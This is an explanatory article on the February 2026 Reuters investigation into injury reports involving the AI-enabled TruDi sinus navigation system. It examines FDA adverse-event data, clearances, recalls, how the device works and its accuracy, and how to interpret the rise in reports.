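# The February 2026 Reuters investigation of patient injuries and AI-enabled surgical devices

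## What Reuters reported and the background needed to read it

On 9 February 2026 the news agency Reuters published *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation of reports that medical devices using artificial intelligence (AI) had malfunctioned or harmed patients. The article draws on safety reports submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that authorizes medical devices for sale. It also draws on court filings, a federal database of payments to doctors, and interviews with doctors, nurses, scientists and regulators, including five current or former FDA scientists who had reviewed AI devices. Judicial protective orders kept reporters from seeing the surgeon's records in one of the two lawsuits the article describes and the supporting material in the other, and Reuters could not independently verify what either suit alleges.

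The main case is the TruDi Navigation System, which shows sinus surgeons where the tip of an instrument is inside the patient's head. Its maker, Acclarent, announced in 2021 that it had added AI to the software. Reuters counted eight unconfirmed reports of malfunction or injury before that change and at least 100 after it. It also described two patients who had strokes and are suing, alleging that the AI contributed. Beyond TruDi, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports on devices that the FDA lists as using AI, including a fetal ultrasound program and a family of heart monitors. FDA scientists told Reuters that staff cuts in 2025 had left the agency less able to review such products.

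Reuters wrote that the role of AI in the TruDi events was unclear, and it did not conclude that AI had injured anyone. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters that the FDA reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" during an operation that went wrong, and that no credible evidence linked the system or its AI to any alleged injury.

According to AP's *J & J Unit Completes Acclarent Acquisition*, Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Ethicon bought Acclarent for $785 million in a deal that closed in 2010. Johnson & Johnson still owned Acclarent when TruDi gained its AI features and when both operations behind the lawsuits took place. In 2023, Integra LifeSciences agreed to buy Acclarent for $275 million in cash, plus $5 million if certain regulatory milestones were met (Integra LifeSciences, 2023). It completed the purchase on 1 April 2024 (Integra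 LifeSciences, 2024).

### How an adverse-event report comes about

Nearly every number in the Reuters article comes from adverse-event reports, which are reports to the FDA that a device malfunctioned or may have been involved in an injury or death. The agency receives over two million a year, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, and publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience).

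The table below lists the duties of people and firms that must file reports, as given in the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. The last row covers those who may file voluntarily.

| Who | What happened | Who must hear of it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause or contribute to either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 working days for events that need urgent action or that the FDA has singled out |
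| Importer | Death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | Malfunction of the same dangerous kind | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
| Hospital, clinic or nursing home | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, clinic or nursing home | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if nobody knows the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, clinic or nursing home | Malfunction without injury | Nobody | None |
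| Doctors, nurses, patients, carers | Any significant problem | Nobody; they may tell the FDA | None |

The reporting threshold for manufacturers is low. The federal rule, eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, requires a manufacturer to report when it has information "from any source" that "reasonably suggests" its device may have contributed to harm, even if the company does not believe that it did.

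If a navigation screen shows an instrument a few millimetres from where it really is, but the surgeon notices and the patient comes to no harm, the hospital has no duty to tell anyone. If nobody mentions the fault, no report exists. But if a nurse mentions it to a company representative, the remark counts as a complaint, because the FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication that alleges a deficiency in a device on the market. The company must then work out whether the same fault would be likely to cause or contribute to a serious injury if it happened again. If so, it has 30 days to file a report.

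Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, so the report on a device usually comes from the company that makes it. That company knows the product best but also has the most to lose from how the report is worded.

Each report consists of form fields and a free-text description. The fields give the brand name, the manufacturer, the authorization number, the date of the event and its type (death, serious injury or malfunction), along with codes that the filer picks for what went wrong with the device and what happened to the patient. Other fields record whether the manufacturer could examine the device and whether it did. The description often includes comments from the manufacturer, and follow-up reports can add to it. The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists no field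 for AI, so a reader learns that AI was involved only if the filer mentioned it or the reader already knows that the product contains AI.

The codes are too broad to supply the missing information. In open data on reports received between 29 April and 27 August 2026, the FDA counted 11,850 uses of "Computer Software Problem", which could apply to either a frozen screen or a bad prediction. It also counted 72,988 uses of a code for adverse events in which the filer identified no problem with the device or its use.

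### What the FDA warns about

The FDA's *Device Adverse Event Overview* says these reports may be incomplete, inaccurate, late, unverified or biased. Before publishing them, the agency replaces trade secrets and personal medical details with the codes "(b)(4)" and "(b)(6)", so the sentence that would explain a failure may be missing. One incident can also produce several reports, for instance when a hospital and a manufacturer both file, so counting reports does not give the number of patients.

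The FDA states that a report "is not evidence that the device caused or contributed to" the outcome. The filer may also deny in the report that the device played any part in the outcome.

The FDA warns against using these reports to work out how often a device causes harm, to compare devices, or to judge whether the rate of events has changed over time, and this last warning applies most directly to the Reuters article. An unknown share of events goes unreported, and the database does not show how many operations took place without trouble. The rise from eight reports before a software change to 100 after it could reflect a worse product, wider use, or more diligent reporting. The increase is still worth investigating, since the FDA also says that clusters of reports can point to previously unknown risks.

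Outside researchers have measured some of these faults. A 2025 study in the medical journal *The BMJ*, led by Alexander Everhart of Washington University in St. Louis, one of the FDA critics whom Reuters quotes, examined about 4.4 million initial reports that manufacturers filed between September 2019 and December 2022. According to HealthDay's *Considerable Proportion of Medical Device Adverse Events Reported Late*, 71% arrived within the 30-day limit, 4.5% arrived after it but within 180 days of the manufacturer learning of the event, and 9.1% arrived after 180 days. The other 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the highest-risk class of device and 6.9% for the lowest, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection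 of patient safety concerns*. Late filing complicates any before-and-after comparison, because counting reports by date of receipt can place an event in a later period than the one in which it occurred.

A second *BMJ* study, from November 2026, examined summary reports, in which a manufacturer covers several events in one filing. The FDA announced in 2019 that it had ended an earlier programme of this kind, but it kept allowing the practice through exemptions that it never made public, according to Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*. In 11% of the summary reports, the manufacturer wrongly stated that the filing covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count. Both studies concern the database as a whole, not TruDi, but they suggest that a raw count from MAUDE can be too high because of duplicates or too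 low because of unreported events, late reports and inaccurate summaries.

The FDA is also replacing the database. In March 2026 it launched a single system for reports on all the products it regulates, and it planned to move device reports there in May. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published in mid-July, still relied on the old database.

### Clearance and recall

A company can get permission to sell many kinds of device in the United States through 510(k) clearance, by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate device. The FDA's *How to Find and Effectively Use Predicate Devices* lists the points of comparison, including intended use, design, materials, performance and safety. The two devices do not have to be identical. The predicate has usually been cleared recently through the same process, though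 it may no longer be sold. Because it may have been cleared by comparison with its own predicate, a new device can be linked to a long series of earlier ones.

A recall is often less drastic than the word suggests. The FDA's *What is a Medical Device Recall?* defines it as a correction or removal that a company undertakes because its device violates FDA law. A correction fixes the device where it is, and may be just a repair, a changed setting or a new label. Companies nearly always start recalls themselves and notify the FDA, which then classifies them by risk. Class I means a reasonable chance of serious health problems or death. Class II covers temporary or reversible harm, or a slight chance of serious harm, and Class III means that harm is unlikely. A recall is better evidence of a fault than an adverse-event report because the company has acknowledged a problem and the FDA has assessed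 it, but it does not establish that the fault injured a particular patient.

### What "AI" means in these devices

The AI in these products is mostly machine learning, which is software whose behaviour developers fit to example data instead of writing it out rule by rule. To build a program that finds the sinuses on a scan, for example, developers can collect many scans on which people have outlined them. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outlines come close to the human ones. The finished program does only that job, and it may do it well on most patients but badly on someone whose anatomy differs from the examples. Deep learning, a term manufacturers like to use, is a type of machine learning that arranges these adjustable numbers in networks with many layers.

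Reuters notes that the FDA authorized the first two AI devices in 1995, and that both used pattern-matching software to screen for cervical cancer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT use a different branch of AI called large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text so that they can reply in text. TruDi does not talk the surgeon through an operation the way a chatbot might.

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices, which had 1,357 entries when Reuters used it. According to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency compiled the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the public summaries of its decisions. The agency says the list is not comprehensive, and a device can be missing because its summary left the terms out. Inclusion on the list is little indication of how much of a product is AI. The list includes both whole MRI scanners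 and small programs that only analyse an image, and a scanner can break down in many ways unrelated to a trained model. The list does not yet mark which devices contain large language models, though the agency says it will look for ways to do so.

### Three separate questions

TruDi is a mixed product of this kind. It had been on the market for about three years before Acclarent added machine learning, so it can fail in ways unrelated to the new software. Any injury in the Reuters article therefore raises three questions: whether the device was in use when the harm occurred, whether it failed, and whether its machine-learning part caused the failure.

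An adverse-event report or a hospital record normally shows whether the device was in use. That alone is little evidence that the device caused the injury, since operations also go wrong when the equipment works perfectly.

It is harder to establish whether the device failed. A surgeon's account helps, but the device's stored data, an examination by the manufacturer, or a fault that engineers can reproduce is better evidence. Even a proven failure may not have caused the injury, because the surgeon may have noticed the wrong reading and ignored it, or caused the damage while the reading was correct.

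To attribute an injury to the machine learning, an investigator would also have to know whether the feature was running, what it produced from that patient's scan, and whether its output affected what the surgeon saw or did. A navigation system can show the wrong position because the scan and the patient's head are misaligned, even if no trained model contributed to the error. MAUDE has no field for any of these details.

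Integra accepts that the reports show TruDi was in use but says they show nothing more. The two patients allege that the device was in use, that it failed, and that the failure came from a fault in the AI. Reuters reported these allegations but could not confirm them, and it could not see the records most likely to show what the surgeon was looking at.

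## How the TruDi system works and what its 2021 software added

TruDi marks the position of the instrument's tip with an icon on a scan of the patient's head, a technique called image-guided navigation. The surgeon also has an endoscope, a thin camera that gives a live picture from inside the nose but cannot show what lies behind bone. The scan shows those hidden structures, and the surgeon can tell where the instrument is relative to them if the icon is in the right place.

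Acclarent launched TruDi in April 2018. It had developed the system with Biosense Webster, another Johnson & Johnson company, and the tracking technology came from Biosense Webster's equipment for following catheters inside a beating heart, according to Hearing Review.

### From the scan to the icon

The process starts with a computed tomography (CT) scan, a series of X-ray slices that software combines into a three-dimensional image. TruDi also accepts magnetic resonance (MR) images. The surgeon navigates using images of the head taken before the operation. This works because bone keeps its shape, but the images do not change when the surgeon removes tissue.

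During surgery, the patient's head rests in the middle of an emitter pad, which produces a weak magnetic field. Each compatible instrument has a magnetic sensor in its tip. The field induces a current in the sensor, which the software uses to calculate the tip's position, according to the summary of TruDi's 2023 clearance, republished by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics. The system updates the position ten times a second, so a tip moving at 10 mm a second would travel 1 mm between updates.

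Patients' heads also move. A second sensor, in a patch on the forehead, gives the software a reference point that moves with the head, so it can correct for the movement.

The software now has the position of the tip relative to the head, but it still has to match that position to a point on the CT scan, a step called registration. *Here Are Some New Advances in Sinus Navigation Systems* (Kean, 2022) describes the method that most systems use. The software builds a model of the surface of the face from the scan. The surgeon then runs a tracked probe over the patient's face, and the software aligns the traced contours with the model. It can then convert any sensor position into a point on the scan and draw the icon there. TruDi comes with a registration probe.

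A poor registration can be hard to notice because the icon still moves smoothly with the instrument. The error can also grow with depth. If the software fits the face well but leaves the scan rotated by 2 degrees, the icon would be nearly right at the pivot point near the surface but about 2.4 mm off 7 cm deeper, roughly where the sphenoid sinus begins. Martin Citardi, a surgeon in Houston who consults for Acclarent, told Kean that accurate registration was essential for any of the more advanced features now becoming possible.

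### Why a few millimetres matter

The sinuses are air-filled spaces in the skull, located in the forehead (frontal), in the cheeks (maxillary), between the eyes (ethmoid), and behind the nose near the centre of the head (sphenoid). Paper-thin bone separates the ethmoid sinuses from the eye sockets, and another thin layer separates them from the brain above. The two carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain, run along the side walls of the sphenoid sinuses, close to the optic nerves. In some people, the bone over the artery is partly missing. The textbook chapter *Visual Computing for ENT Surgery Planning* attributes the difficulty of ear, nose and throat (ENT) surgery to how densely such structures are packed.

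A surgeon who goes a few millimetres too high can puncture the base of the skull and cause a leak of cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain. Going too far sideways in the sphenoid sinus can injure a carotid artery, and the resulting bleeding or clot can cause a stroke.

Balloon sinuplasty, the operation in both lawsuits, involves less cutting than conventional sinus surgery. The surgeon guides a small balloon into a sinus opening and inflates it to widen the opening. According to Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2022), surgeons should never push a guidewire or balloon catheter against unknown resistance, because this can injure tissue.

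### How accurate the position is

Acclarent tested TruDi in two main ways. On the bench, it compared the system's readings with those of a highly accurate robot throughout the system's working space. In simulated use, testers carried out the whole procedure, including registering a CT scan and navigating an instrument. The table gives the results from the clearance summaries, with standard deviations in brackets. The figures for the first version and V2 come from Innolitics' *TruDi Navigation System*, which reproduces the 2020 summary.

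| Version | Clearance | Bench error | Error in simulated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | K173628, March 2018 | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 0.63 mm (0.2) |
| V2 | K192397, January 2020 | 0.55 mm (0.7) | 1.1 mm (0.2) |
| V3 | K231862, July 2023 | 0.55 mm (0.2) | 1.2 mm (0.2) |

The gap between the two columns for V2 and V3 suggests that registration and handling add about as much error as tracking. Most of the increase in simulated-use error came with V2, which replaced a ring-shaped field generator with the emitter pad. Acclarent launched its AI features 20 months after the FDA cleared V2, so those features do not explain the increase.

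All these results are better than the official specification of 2 mm root-mean-square (RMS) error. RMS error is the square root of the average squared error, so individual errors can be larger than 2 mm. In its manual, Acclarent instead promises a tip position "within 2 mm", which a reader could easily take as an upper limit.

A worked example shows the difference. It is an illustration and does not use measurements from TruDi. Assume that the errors along the three axes (left-right, up-down and front-back) are independent, follow a normal distribution around zero and have the same standard deviation, σ. The average squared distance between the icon and the real tip is then 3σ². For an RMS of 2 mm, σ must be 2/√3, or about 1.15 mm. Under these assumptions:

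- half of all errors are larger than 1.8 mm
- 39% are larger than 2 mm
- 5% are larger than 3.2 mm
- 1% are larger than 3.9 mm.

If the RMS error were 1.2 mm, close to the simulated-use result, only 5% of errors would exceed 1.9 mm. But real errors are unlikely to be independent from one moment to the next, because a bad registration shifts the icon in much the same way for as long as the instrument stays in one area. In the 2 mm example, the worst 5% of errors might therefore be concentrated in one patient in 20, whose icon is wrong for much of the operation, rather than scattered briefly across every operation.

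The manual also gives an angular accuracy of within 6 degrees, which affects how the software draws the instrument's direction. With a 6-degree error, a point 20 mm back from the tip would appear about 2 mm to one side of its real position, even if the tip was shown correctly.

### What TruSeg and TruPath do

On 30 September 2021, Acclarent (2021) announced what it called the first ENT navigation system to use AI. The new software had two features, TruSeg and TruPath, and the company said the software used "a machine learning algorithm" for planning and navigation.

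TruSeg automatically segments the preoperative CT scan, marking which parts of it belong to which anatomical structure. The labelled structures then act as "beacons", and the system alerts the surgeon when a tracked instrument gets close to one. Acclarent's *TruDi Navigation System Instructions for Use* (2020), written for the software before the AI launch, already has a section on marking beacons. TruSeg added the ability to outline the structures automatically.

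The release gives the eyes and the brain as examples of structures that TruSeg labels. It does not mention the carotid artery, which is at issue in both lawsuits, so it does not show whether surgeons could expect a warning near that artery.

An alert also depends on the icon showing the tip's position correctly, so it isn't an independent check on the navigation. The software compares the tracked position of the tip with the labelled structure. If the icon appears 3 mm farther from an artery than the tip really is, the alert will come 3 mm too late, however good the segmentation is.

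TruPath calculates the shortest valid path that does not cross bone. According to a company post quoted by Reuters, the path runs between two points that the physician specifies. The surgeon still chooses the target and moves the instrument.

It is less clear whether TruPath itself uses machine learning. *Three Dimensional Mapping System For Cranial Surgical Pathways And Method* (Palti, Bettan and colleagues, 2021), a Biosense Webster patent application, describes a way to find such a path. The user picks a start and an end on the scan. The software then builds the path one voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) at a time. At each step it scores the neighbouring voxels by their distance from the two ends, and penalises any too close to dense material.

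In one version, "too close" means within 0.8 mm, and "dense" means at least −500 on the Hounsfield scale, where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Soft tissue therefore counts as an obstacle, as well as bone. The closer a voxel is to an obstacle, the larger the penalty. These rules were all written by hand rather than learned from examples. A second application, *Efficient Automatic Finding of Minimal Ear-Nose-Throat (ENT) Path for Probe* (Pinsky, Gliner and Palti), likewise starts by identifying the voxels that a probe can pass through. Companies often patent methods they never sell, so neither document establishes how TruPath works, but they show that the maker had a way to build such a feature without machine learning.

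The launch release contains no accuracy figures for TruSeg or TruPath. Jeff Hopkins, then Acclarent's president, praised TruDi's "consistent accuracy", but the footnote cites a November 2018 manual, written almost three years before the AI launch. Donna Fernihough's lawsuit alleges that the company set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

Other software has had difficulty identifying thin bone on CT scans. Rhinodiagnost (2020), a sinus-imaging project, compared a neural network's segmentation with that of a trained person. The two agreed on more than 99% of pixels for air but only 95–96% for bone, because thin bone looks much like the tissue around it. Even a trained person often cannot tell exactly where the bone is. A path that appears to avoid bone could therefore cross a thin wall that the software missed. Percentages like these can also overstate how reliable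 the software is, because most pixels in a scan are easy to classify and only a few are in places where a mistake would be dangerous.

The release ends with safety information, including a warning that inaccurate navigation could lead to unintended injury to the eye sockets or the central nervous system. The April 2018 announcement of the original system carried the same warning, word for word, so it is not an admission about AI.

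### Where an error could come from

When a surgeon ends up in the wrong place, an icon or label on the display may have been wrong, or the display may have been accurate. The table lists the main possibilities.

| Source of error | What could go wrong | What the surgeon would see | Could machine learning cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Metal or electrical noise distorts the field, or the emitter pad moves | Icon in the wrong place, a warning, or no icon | Not in the system as Acclarent describes it |
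| Registration | The scan and the head do not line up, or the forehead patch slips | Icon consistently off in one area | Only if a trained model helps with the alignment, and no public document describes one |
| Instrument geometry | The software has the wrong shape or sensor position for an instrument | Icon off for that instrument only | Unlikely; an incorrect setting would be enough |
| Segmentation | TruSeg outlines a structure wrongly or misses it | Wrong label, or a late or missing alert | Yes |
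| Path | TruPath draws a route through thin bone or too close to a structure | A misleading line on the scan | Possibly, if it is a trained model or relies on the output of one |
| Reading the screen | The surgeon misjudges depth or relies too much on the alerts | A correct picture | Only indirectly, by encouraging too much trust |

The system's built-in protections are strongest against tracking errors. When it detects a low level of metal interference, its green crosshairs turn yellow. With stronger interference, it stops displaying the instrument, and it can switch navigation off. The manual advises surgeons not to navigate while using electrocautery (sealing or cutting tissue with an electric current), which can reduce accuracy. If the position still seems wrong after staff have removed nearby metal, the surgeon should stop navigating and continue with the endoscope alone.

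That advice requires someone to notice the problem. The first general warning in the March 2022 manual is that surgeons should verify instrument positions throughout the procedure using their usual clinical practice. The corresponding warnings in the October 2020 manual lack this instruction. Acclarent gave no reason for adding it, and the change could reflect new features, complaints or better drafting.

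An instrument's shape matters because surgeons use tools of different shapes and can reshape some of them. The TruDi Curette, a scraping instrument, has its sensor in the tip and comes with a tool for bending the shaft, according to the clearance summary on Innolitics. A fault in how the software displayed the curette led to a recall in 2023.

### Does the machine learning affect the icon?

Nothing in the public documents shows that the AI software changed how TruDi tracks position, and several details suggest that it did not. The manuals from before and after the AI launch use the same words to describe the tracking, in which the position comes from the interaction between the emitter pad's field and the sensors. Both state the same accuracy, 2 mm and 6 degrees. The 2022 manual covers TruSeg and TruPath in the chapter on planning, separately from registration and navigation.

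This evidence is limited because a manual describes what users need to know and can omit changes inside the program. *ENT image registration* (Zoabi, Pinsky and colleagues, 2024) describes a Biosense Webster registration method in which software automatically finds the patient's eyes on the CT scan. A trained model could do this, and a mistake could shift the icon. But the company applied for this patent in 2017, four years before the AI launch, and the patent's abstract does not mention machine learning.

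The new features also arrived in a software update, and any update can introduce ordinary programming errors. Such an error could put the icon in the wrong place even if TruSeg worked perfectly, and would be a fault in the 2021 software but not in its AI.

Most of the injury reports allegedly involved wrong information about where the instrument was. On the public evidence, machine learning is least likely to have caused that type of failure. A missing alert or a bad path would point much more directly to the new features.

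### Which clearance covered the AI software

The FDA first cleared the system in March 2018 as the Acclarent ENT Navigation System. Its predicate was Biosense Webster's CARTO ENT Navigation System, and the submission included no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *Acclarent ENT Navigation System (K173628)*.

Biosense Webster submitted the second version in September 2019. The FDA cleared it on 30 January 2020, after 149 days, according to the database entry for *K192397*. The clearance extended the system's use to the skull base. The company tested the second version on the bench and in cadavers. The clearance summary does not mention machine learning, automatic segmentation or path calculation.

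The FDA cleared the third version, K231862, on 21 July 2023 after a much faster review of 28 days. Acclarent used a Special 510(k), a shorter route for certain changes to a company's own device, according to the entry *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)*. The clearance was based on bench tests, without clinical data. The summary lists software improvements over V2, including manual editing of segmentation and a three-dimensional view of the path to the target, but does not mention AI either.

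The AI features went on sale between these two clearances. The description of the 2023 changes as "manual editing" and "3D visualization" suggests that the product already had segmentation and path-finding. The manuals are consistent with this, since software version 2.1.1, from October 2020, has neither TruSeg nor TruPath, and version 2.3, from March 2022, has both.

The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) provides the best clue to the regulatory status of the 2021 software. It covers software version 2.3.1 and lists the clearance number as K192397. The FDA thus linked software from the AI generation to a clearance it had granted 20 months before the launch, and the summary of that clearance describes none of the new features.

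That does not establish that the FDA reviewed TruSeg and TruPath under K192397, or that Acclarent broke any rule. Companies can make some software changes without a new submission if they judge that the changes do not significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Acclarent may have made that judgement, or the FDA may have seen the features in a submission that the public summaries do not describe. The public record does not show which submission, if any, covered the AI software at its launch. None of the three clearance summaries for the navigation system includes data on how accurately TruSeg identifies a structure or how often TruPath draws a safe path.

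## TruDi injury and malfunction reports before and after 2021

Before Acclarent launched its AI software in September 2021, the FDA had received reports of seven TruDi malfunctions and one patient injury. Since then, according to Reuters, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, describing injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. All the reports are unconfirmed.

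Reuters describes four of the injuries. Cerebrospinal fluid reportedly leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon reportedly mistakenly punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two more patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery. These two patients are suing, and the same surgeon operated on both, according to their lawsuits. Most of the injuries allegedly involved TruDi showing the surgeon the wrong position for an instrument inside the patient's head.

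Reuters gives no report numbers for these cases and does not quote the manufacturer's accounts of them, which are the most useful part of an entry. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, a study of 14 years of FDA data, notes that these accounts can record what the company did to find or fix the problem. For the skull-base puncture, the account might show that engineers tested the system and found it accurate, that they found a bent instrument, or that the hospital never returned anything to test, and each of these would change how a reader should interpret the case.

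Even a full entry might not show which software the hospital was running. The FDA's list of fields includes model, catalogue and lot numbers and any recall connected with the event, but not the software version. "After 2021" therefore refers only to dates, so if a hospital was still using the October 2020 software in 2022, its reports would count towards the total after the AI launch.

### Reports per year

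Reuters puts the period before the 2021 launch at about three years, so the eight reports from that period average about 2.7 a year. The 100 reports in the roughly 4.2 years from the launch to November 2025 average 24 a year, about nine times the earlier rate. Doctors treated the first TruDi patients on 16 April 2018, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Acclarent launches 3-D navigation system for ENT procedures*. If the first period starts on that date, it lasts nearly three and a half years, the earlier rate is 2.3 a year, and the increase is about tenfold.

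Eight reports are too few to support a figure as precise as "ninefold". If reports arrive independently and at a steady rate within each period, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about fivefold to about 25-fold, so chance alone does not explain the rise.

The injuries are weaker evidence because there are so few of them, with one before and at least 10 after. If surgeons used TruDi equally often in both periods and the risk never changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of one or none of the 11 injuries falling in the first period. At the same constant risk, the chance rises to about 12% if surgeons used the system twice as often in the second period, and to about 42% if they used it four times as often. Moderate growth in use would therefore be enough to make the injury count unremarkable.

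A simple formula shows what else a reader would need to know:

reports per year = operations per year × faults per operation × share of faults that someone reports

A tenfold rise in reports reflects the combined changes in the number of operations, the share of faults reported, and the number of faults per operation. If operations quadrupled and the share reported rose by half, for example, faults per operation would have risen by a factor of about 1.7. If operations rose tenfold, faults per operation need not have changed. A higher fault rate could come from new instruments or bad calibration as well as machine learning.

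### Use, instruments and reporting habits

Use of TruDi certainly grew after it started at two US facilities in April 2018, so the early months of the "before" period had almost no operations that could have led to injury or malfunction reports. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026* (2025), a copy of the FDA's recall data, lists an October 2025 recall of 1,198 TruDi instrument adapters, which gives a rough idea of the later scale. If each system has one adapter, more than a thousand systems were in the field by then. But hospitals may keep spares, and the recall covered only certain versions of the part, so this is not a count of systems.

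Sales figures also support this, but not conclusively. Integra LifeSciences (2025) reported that sales of TruDi's navigated disposables, the tracked instruments that hospitals use up and reorder, grew in the second quarter of 2025, and it reported growth again in the third. Sales of sinus balloons fell in both quarters, and the company did not report the number of TruDi systems or operations.

The range of tracked instruments also widened. BEUDAMED's *FDA 510(k)*, a compilation of FDA records, lists clearance dates of July 2018 for the suction instruments, May 2019 for a guidewire, August 2020 for the curette and July 2022 for a shaver blade. Each new tool lets surgeons use navigation for more of an operation, but also adds another shape and calibration that can be wrong in the software. The shaver blade was cleared after the AI launch, so any reports about it could fall only in the later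 period.

Reporting habits may also have changed after Integra took over. Its 2025 results describe a company-wide compliance plan and regular updates to the FDA about a warning letter. The results do not connect them with TruDi, but a company under such scrutiny has a reason to file reports it might not have filed before. The lawsuits could also have added reports, because a legal complaint can require a manufacturer to file one.

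Duplicates could inflate the later total. Acclarent and its partner Biosense Webster could both have filed reports on the same operation. FDA rules also require a manufacturer that hears about an event involving another firm's device to forward the information to the agency, which adds it to MAUDE. A report that names several devices appears in search results once for each device, so a careless researcher could count one event twice if the report named both a TruDi console and a TruDi curette. Reuters does not explain how it handled duplicates in the TruDi reports.

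Nobody has published how often surgeons switched on TruSeg or TruPath. If they used the features in one operation in 20, most of the later reports would probably be about operations that didn't use them.

Manufacturers can supply some of this information. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a MAUDE study of a gel used in cancer treatment, used yearly US sales figures from the manufacturer to compare reports with use. Integra could release the same figures for TruDi, along with the number of systems running each version of the software.

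### Miscalibrated instruments

Some of the reported position errors may have come from a fault in the instruments. On 12 November 2021, six weeks after the AI launch, Acclarent began recalling 1,543 TruDi suction instruments, which are tubes that clear blood and tissue and have tips that the system tracks. They had the wrong calibration, so the displayed position might not meet the accuracy specification. RegDataLab's *Z-0415-2022* (2021) lists what could happen if the surgeon did not notice: a delay, reversible tissue damage, damage to the carotid artery or optic nerve, or a leak of cerebrospinal fluid. Apart from the delay and the optic nerve damage, these closely match the injuries Reuters found.

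The lot numbers in the recall look like dates and run from March 2019 to July 2021. If they are dates, surgeons could have been using miscalibrated instruments for more than two years before the AI launch. The instruments last for 30 reprocessing cycles, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0824-2020* (2020), so surgeons could have used 1,543 of them in as many as 46,000 operations, though the real number is probably much lower. Yet the FDA received only eight reports on TruDi in that period. Many of the errors may have been too small to notice, but eight still looks like an undercount, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was.

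The recall may also have led to more reports, because hospitals that received the notice had a reason to check their instruments and mention problems they had previously dismissed.

The same kind of fault led to recalls both before and after the AI software was introduced. In March 2019, two and a half years before the software, Acclarent recalled 14 suction instruments because calibration problems made the system display the tip's orientation incorrectly. In July 2024, Integra recalled another 265 because the displayed tip position might differ from the real one, according to RegDataLab's *Z-2507-2024* (2024). The October 2025 adapter recall was also for an accuracy problem, which occurred when hospitals combined certain versions of the adapter and patient tracker.

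Three recalls since the AI launch together cover about 3,000 parts that could make TruDi less accurate, and none of their notices mentions machine learning. A fourth recall, from September 2023, concerned software, and the FDA record links it to the display of the curette.

TruDi has had more of these recalls than its competitors. FDA's *TPLC* page, which collects the agency's records on ear, nose and throat navigation systems, lists five recalls between December 2021 and November 2025. Acclarent or Integra issued four, and Stryker issued the other. Medtronic, Brainlab, Fiagon and ClaroNav also have clearances in this category but no recalls listed. The recalls show that TruDi had repeated, acknowledged accuracy problems during the years in which the reports increased. They do not rank the systems by safety, because a company that looks harder for faults may recall more often.

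### How TruDi compares with other systems

Surgical navigation systems showed instruments in the wrong place on the screen before Acclarent added AI to TruDi. In June 2017, before TruDi was on the market, the FDA warned surgeons about accuracy errors in such systems. Some errors had led to deaths or serious injuries, according to *Frameless Stereotaxic Navigation Systems* (2017), the American Society of Anesthesiologists' notice relaying the warning. The FDA attributed the errors to many factors and did not think any one system was riskier than the others.

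The closest comparison is *Adverse Events Associated With Image-Guided Sinus Navigation in Endoscopic Sinus Surgery* (2022), which covers MAUDE reports on all makers' sinus navigation systems from 2018 to 2022. It identifies 1,857 events in 1,565 reports. The most common problem was a system that did not work at all (512 events), followed by imprecision (427) and trouble sensing the instrument (277). Only 23 events involved harm to a patient, including 14 cerebrospinal fluid leaks, four injuries inside the skull and three cases of bleeding.

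Acclarent said TruDi was the first such system with AI. If that is right, nearly all of those 427 cases of imprecision involved systems without AI, because the study came out in June 2022. A report that TruDi showed the wrong position is therefore an ordinary complaint about this kind of device, and it doesn't suggest that AI was the cause unless something else in the report does.

Imprecision was also associated with harm. The odds of a fluid leak were 16.5 times as high with imprecision as with the other device problems, though the 95% confidence interval is wide (3.66 to 74) because there were only 14 leaks. Some of this association could be a reporting effect, since surgeons may be more likely to check the navigation and report an error after puncturing the skull base than after an uneventful operation. Still, the finding makes it plausible that navigation errors could lead to the injuries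 described in the TruDi reports.

BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026) gives more recent figures for reports under the FDA's product code for ear, nose and throat navigation. The table lists them with the TruDi figures and those from a balloon sinuplasty study that Physician's Weekly summarized.

| Devices and period | Reports or events | Involving injury | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruDi, April 2018 to September 2021 | 8 | 1 | 13% |
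| TruDi, late 2021 to November 2025 | at least 100 | at least 10 people | about 10% |
| All sinus navigation, 2018 to 2022 | 1,857 | 23 | 1.2% |
| All ENT navigation, July 2022 to June 2024 | 414 | 20 | 4.8% |
| All ENT navigation, July 2024 to June 2026 | 420 | 15, plus 1 death | 3.8% |
| Balloon sinuplasty devices | 78 | about 34 | 43.5% |

Injuries make up about the same share of the TruDi reports before and after the launch. If the whole rise came from companies filing more reports on trivial faults, that share should have dropped. The single injury before the launch is too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits growing use at least as well as it fits increased reporting of trivial faults.

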